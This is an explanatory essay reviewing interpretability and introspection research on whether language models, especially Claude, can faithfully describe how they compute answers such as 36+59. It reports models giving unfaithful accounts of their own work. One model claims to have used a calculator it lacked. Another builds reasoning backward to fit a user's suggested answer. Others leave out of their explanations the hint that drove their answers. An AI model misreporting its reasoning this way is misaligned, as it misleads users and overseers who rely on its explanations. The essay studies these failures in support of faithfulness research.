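### An explanation written after the answer

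Claude wrote 95 in one forward pass and the explanation in many later ones. By then, 36, 59 and 95 were all in the text, so Claude could write a correct explanation without any information about how it had produced 95.

The later passes may still have had access to that information, because attention can draw on the position where Claude computed 95. The features for "ends in 5" and "about 92" could therefore influence the explanation, at least in layers after the ones that computed them. They could do so whether or not the explanation mentions them.

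Claude may also have used the school method while writing the explanation. To write 15 after "6+9=", it has to find that sum, and once "carried the 1" is in the text, later passes can use the 1 to get the tens digit, 9. If so, the steps describe this second calculation fairly well and are wrong only about the first.

Alternatively, Claude may have chosen steps to fit the 95 that was already there. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by replacing Claude's answer with 85 and asking how it got that. If Claude calculates afresh, it should reach 95 and notice the mistake. If it works back from the answer, it should produce steps that lead to 85.

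### Working written before the answer

Models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If Claude writes "carry the 1" before it gives the sum, later passes through the model can use the 1, but the same words written after the answer can't have helped to produce it.

Writing the steps first doesn't guarantee that they are genuine, though. Lindsey and colleagues traced three cases in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to work out a number as part of a longer problem:

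- For the square root of 0.64, Claude's steps matched its internal computation. The graph shows it finding the square root of 64, which is 8.
- For the cosine of 23423, Claude claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph shows no real calculation, and Claude appears to have guessed. The researchers add that it might have done some calculation their method can't detect.
- In another version of the cosine problem, the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the graph shows Claude dividing 4 by 5 to get a cosine of 0.8.

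The third case is motivated reasoning, because the suggested answer determines the step that is supposed to lead to it. A reader who checked the step might well accept it, since the cosine of 23423 radians is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8.

When the researchers suppressed Claude's features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, its response moved away from 0.8. When they changed the answer that the user suggested, Claude's reasoning in the cosine problem consistently ended at the new suggestion, but in the square root problem it always found that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing.

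These are selected examples, and the researchers already had a clear idea of what they would find. Their graphs also don't explain why Claude paid attention to the user's suggestion. But the examples show that a written step can be part of the real calculation, made up, or chosen to fit an answer. Claude's explanation of 36+59 resembles the third case in that the answer was already fixed, but here Claude had produced the answer itself, and it was correct.

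### Written carries in Olmo

Dalton's study of Olmo 3 7B gives more systematic evidence about written carries by comparing three versions of the model from successive stages of training. The first learned from example answers, the second also from comparisons between better and worse answers, and the final one also from rewards for answers that a program could check.

Each version solved sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers, both directly and with written working. Only the final version did significantly better with working, by 6.2 percentage points on the problems where it finished both kinds of response. Its gain was not significantly larger than the first version's.

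Dalton then gave each version the working written by another. Accuracy depended more on which version wrote the working than on which version read it. All three versions were more accurate with working from the final version, so its advantage seems to come from writing useful steps rather than from a special ability to use its own.

To find out which steps mattered, Dalton blocked later tokens from attending to each piece of the working in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Steps that applied a carry or split up a number had more influence in the two later versions than in the first. Repeating the problem and formatting the text had little influence in any version.

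Predictions can change a lot without the answer getting worse. The second version was about as sensitive to written carries as the final one, but without a comparable gain in accuracy. Still, the written carries clearly affected what came next, whereas Dalton's attempts to control carries inside the same model mostly failed. So a model may use a carry it has written down without having a matching internal signal that researchers can control.

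The study doesn't test explanations written after an answer. Researchers could compare the two orders directly by asking a model for 36+59 twice, once with the working before the answer and once with it after. Blocking attention to "carry the 1" should sometimes change the answer when the working comes first, but could change only the rest of the explanation when the answer comes first.

### Which results a model can put into words

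A model can describe its calculation accurately only if information about that calculation is available to the parts of the model that produce words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) studies which internal information is available to those parts, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The method, called the Jacobian lens, looks for activity that makes the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For layer *ℓ*, it calculates

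*J*(*ℓ*) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*ℓ*, *t*)

Here *h*(*ℓ*, *t*) is the residual stream at layer *ℓ* and position *t*, and *h*(final, *t*′) is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in *h*(*ℓ*, *t*) alters *h*(final, *t*′). The researchers average it over positions and 1,000 prompts so it reflects what the activity generally leads the model to say. They then multiply the activity at layer *ℓ* by *J*(*ℓ*) and convert the result into scores for the possible tokens, which gives a ranked list of words.

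In one experiment, the researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in early layers, then "nine", and then "seven". In the last layers, it showed the next piece of the word Claude was copying.

So Claude can hold an intermediate result in a form it could report, even while it writes something else. But the results "nine" and "seven" don't show how Claude squared 3 or subtracted 2. Similarly, Claude could have access to the number 95 but not to the pathways that produced it.

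The researchers also found that only a small part of a concept's representation supports Claude's ability to report the concept in words. They asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then tried to change which one it named. They separated the activity for each concept into the part that the lens captures and the rest. The captured part accounted for about 6–7% of the variation, yet swapping it put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest at the same strength.

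Another experiment shows that a model can use information without being ready to name it. Claude read the same passage after being asked either to predict the next word or to name that word's part of speech. When asked to predict the word, Claude chose a suitable adjective, but "adjective" appeared among the top words in the lens only when Claude was asked for the part of speech.

The order of the addition exchange may matter here. Claude had already answered 95 when the user asked about its method, so nothing had prompted it to make that method reportable while it was adding. It might give a better account if it were told beforehand that the question was coming. That account could still be another standard explanation, so researchers would need to compare it with a new graph.

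The lens would also be worth trying on 36+59 itself. Finding words such as "fifteen" or "carry" in the middle layers would be interesting. Their absence would be harder to interpret, because the basic lens covers only single-token concepts, and "ends in 5" and "about 92" each take more than one token. The evidence also comes mainly from a newer model than the one Lindsey and colleagues asked about addition.

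Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares what a model can report and use in reasoning with what a person can. People can describe an image that comes to mind or a plan they are making, but not the brain activity that controls their posture or turns lines on a screen into words. If the comparison holds for addition, it isn't unusual for Claude to use a process it can't describe. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

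### Whether models can report on their own activity

Even if some internal information is available for report, a model may not use it when asked about itself. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this in nine Claude models, including 3.5 Haiku. The study sets four conditions for a genuine report:

- **Accuracy:** the description must be correct.
- **Grounding:** the description must depend on the internal state, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
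- **Internality:** the model must not have worked out the description by reading its own earlier output.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model must represent the fact that it is in that state before it says so.

Claude's account of addition fails the first condition, and the study lists inaccurate descriptions of calculation among the ways models fall short. It probably fails the second condition too, but nobody has published a test of that.

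To test grounding, Lindsey added the pattern of activity for a randomly chosen word to a model's residual stream. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject thoughts and asked whether it noticed one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. None of the publicly released models claimed to notice anything in 100 trials without an injection.

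Success depended heavily on the question. When Opus 4.1 was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested it had recognised the injection. This supports the objection that Claude may be able to report more than its answer to a casual question about 36+59 shows.

Another experiment in the same study is closer to the addition exchange, because it concerns a reply the model has apparently already given. Lindsey replaced the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before the reply, Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as intentional. Injecting the concept after the reply had no similar effect.

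So later passes can use earlier internal activity to answer a question about a reply. This means Claude's inaccurate account of addition can't be explained by saying that the relevant activity is always inaccessible once the answer is written. But after using its earlier activity to judge whether it had intended the word "bread", Opus 4.1 also made up reasons why the word had come to mind.

The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, though many other models showed it to some degree. None of these experiments required a model to describe a sequence of steps, which is much harder than recognising a concept or an intention.

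Studies of open models suggest similar limits. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test and found that models could detect that something was wrong but could not reliably identify the injected concept. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words. For addition, the equivalent would be a model that detects something unusual about a suppressed pathway but still describes carrying the one.

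In a summary on LessWrong, Macar and colleagues report that open models detect injected concepts at modest rates without false alarms. They found no such ability in base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. This fits the idea that imitating explanations doesn't by itself teach a model to examine its own activity, but it doesn't show that later training teaches a model to describe how it adds.

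### Whether an explanation uses the cause of an answer

The injection tests involve artificial activity, but Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied explanations of ordinary answers whose cause was known. The experiment added a sentence to multiple-choice questions, saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made three small open models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often.

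When asked to explain their choice, three of the four models tested for this credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. As with addition, the models' explanations left out an important part of what had produced the answer.

Eftekharizadeh points out that the computation that produces the explanation may not use the real cause, or it may use the cause even though the explanation leaves it out. The text is the same either way, so only experiments on the model's internals can distinguish the two possibilities.

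Most of the effect in those experiments may have had nothing to do with the option the expert named. In the strongest case among the three main models, a direction in the model's activity predicted that option with an *R*² of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect, and changing the activity along this direction affected the explanation. Eftekharizadeh then repeated the whole procedure with the labels scrambled, so that the new direction could not represent the named option. Changing the activity along the new direction still produced 61–76% of the effect.

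None of the three main models passed all the controls. A fourth passed one test, but the interventions compared changed its activity by different amounts. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the link between cause and explanation is "not established", which is weaker than saying there is no link.

The same caution applies to 36+59. Claude's explanation is inaccurate, but this alone doesn't show that the features that added the numbers had no influence on it. To find out, researchers could keep 95 in the text, suppress sum ~92 at the position where Claude computed the answer, and measure how the probability of each word in the explanation changes. They would also need to suppress unrelated features by the same amount for comparison, since almost any disturbance could change the wording a little.

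### Training a model to describe itself

If the problem is that ordinary training never rewards accurate self-description, training for it directly might help. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the results of interpretability experiments.

One task was to predict how changing a model's internal activity would affect its answer to a factual prompt, such as one about capitals. Another was to predict how removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would affect the answer. The table shows how often different models gave a completely correct prediction about Qwen3-8B.

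| Model making the prediction | Changing internal activity | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, not trained to explain | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Without this training, Qwen was very poor at describing what influenced its answers. On the hint task, it predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although the hint changed the answer in about half the cases. So an inaccurate account from an untrained model doesn't prove that the model could never learn to give an accurate one.

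Qwen also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, which Li and colleagues interpret as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. Their other results suggest that similarity explains much of the advantage. When the task was to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B, the closely related Llama-3-8B did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, with scores of 77.0 and 76.2 out of 100. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9. Its score rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a mapping between the two models' activity.

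Lindsey's review of earlier work describes the same dispute. Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict that behaviour. Song and colleagues argued that models are simply better at predicting models similar to them, and that a model is most similar to itself.

The setup also differs from asking Claude how it added. The trained model was a modified copy of the one it described. In the task about internal activity, the researchers gave it the relevant activity as input, so it didn't have to find that activity itself after giving an answer.

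The method would suit addition because operand plots and suppression tests provide answers to train on. For example, a model could learn to predict that suppressing the _6 feature changes 95 to 98. Researchers would then need to test the model on interventions unlike those in its training, such as ones on subtraction, to see whether it had learned more than facts about addition.

Claude could accurately describe how it adds without examining its own computation. Lindsey notes that a model may correctly call itself a transformer only because it learned to say so. The findings about 36+59 are now public, so a newer model could have read that Claude estimates the size and finds the last digit separately, and could repeat this when asked how it adds. A better test would be to suppress one of the pathways and see whether the description changes too.
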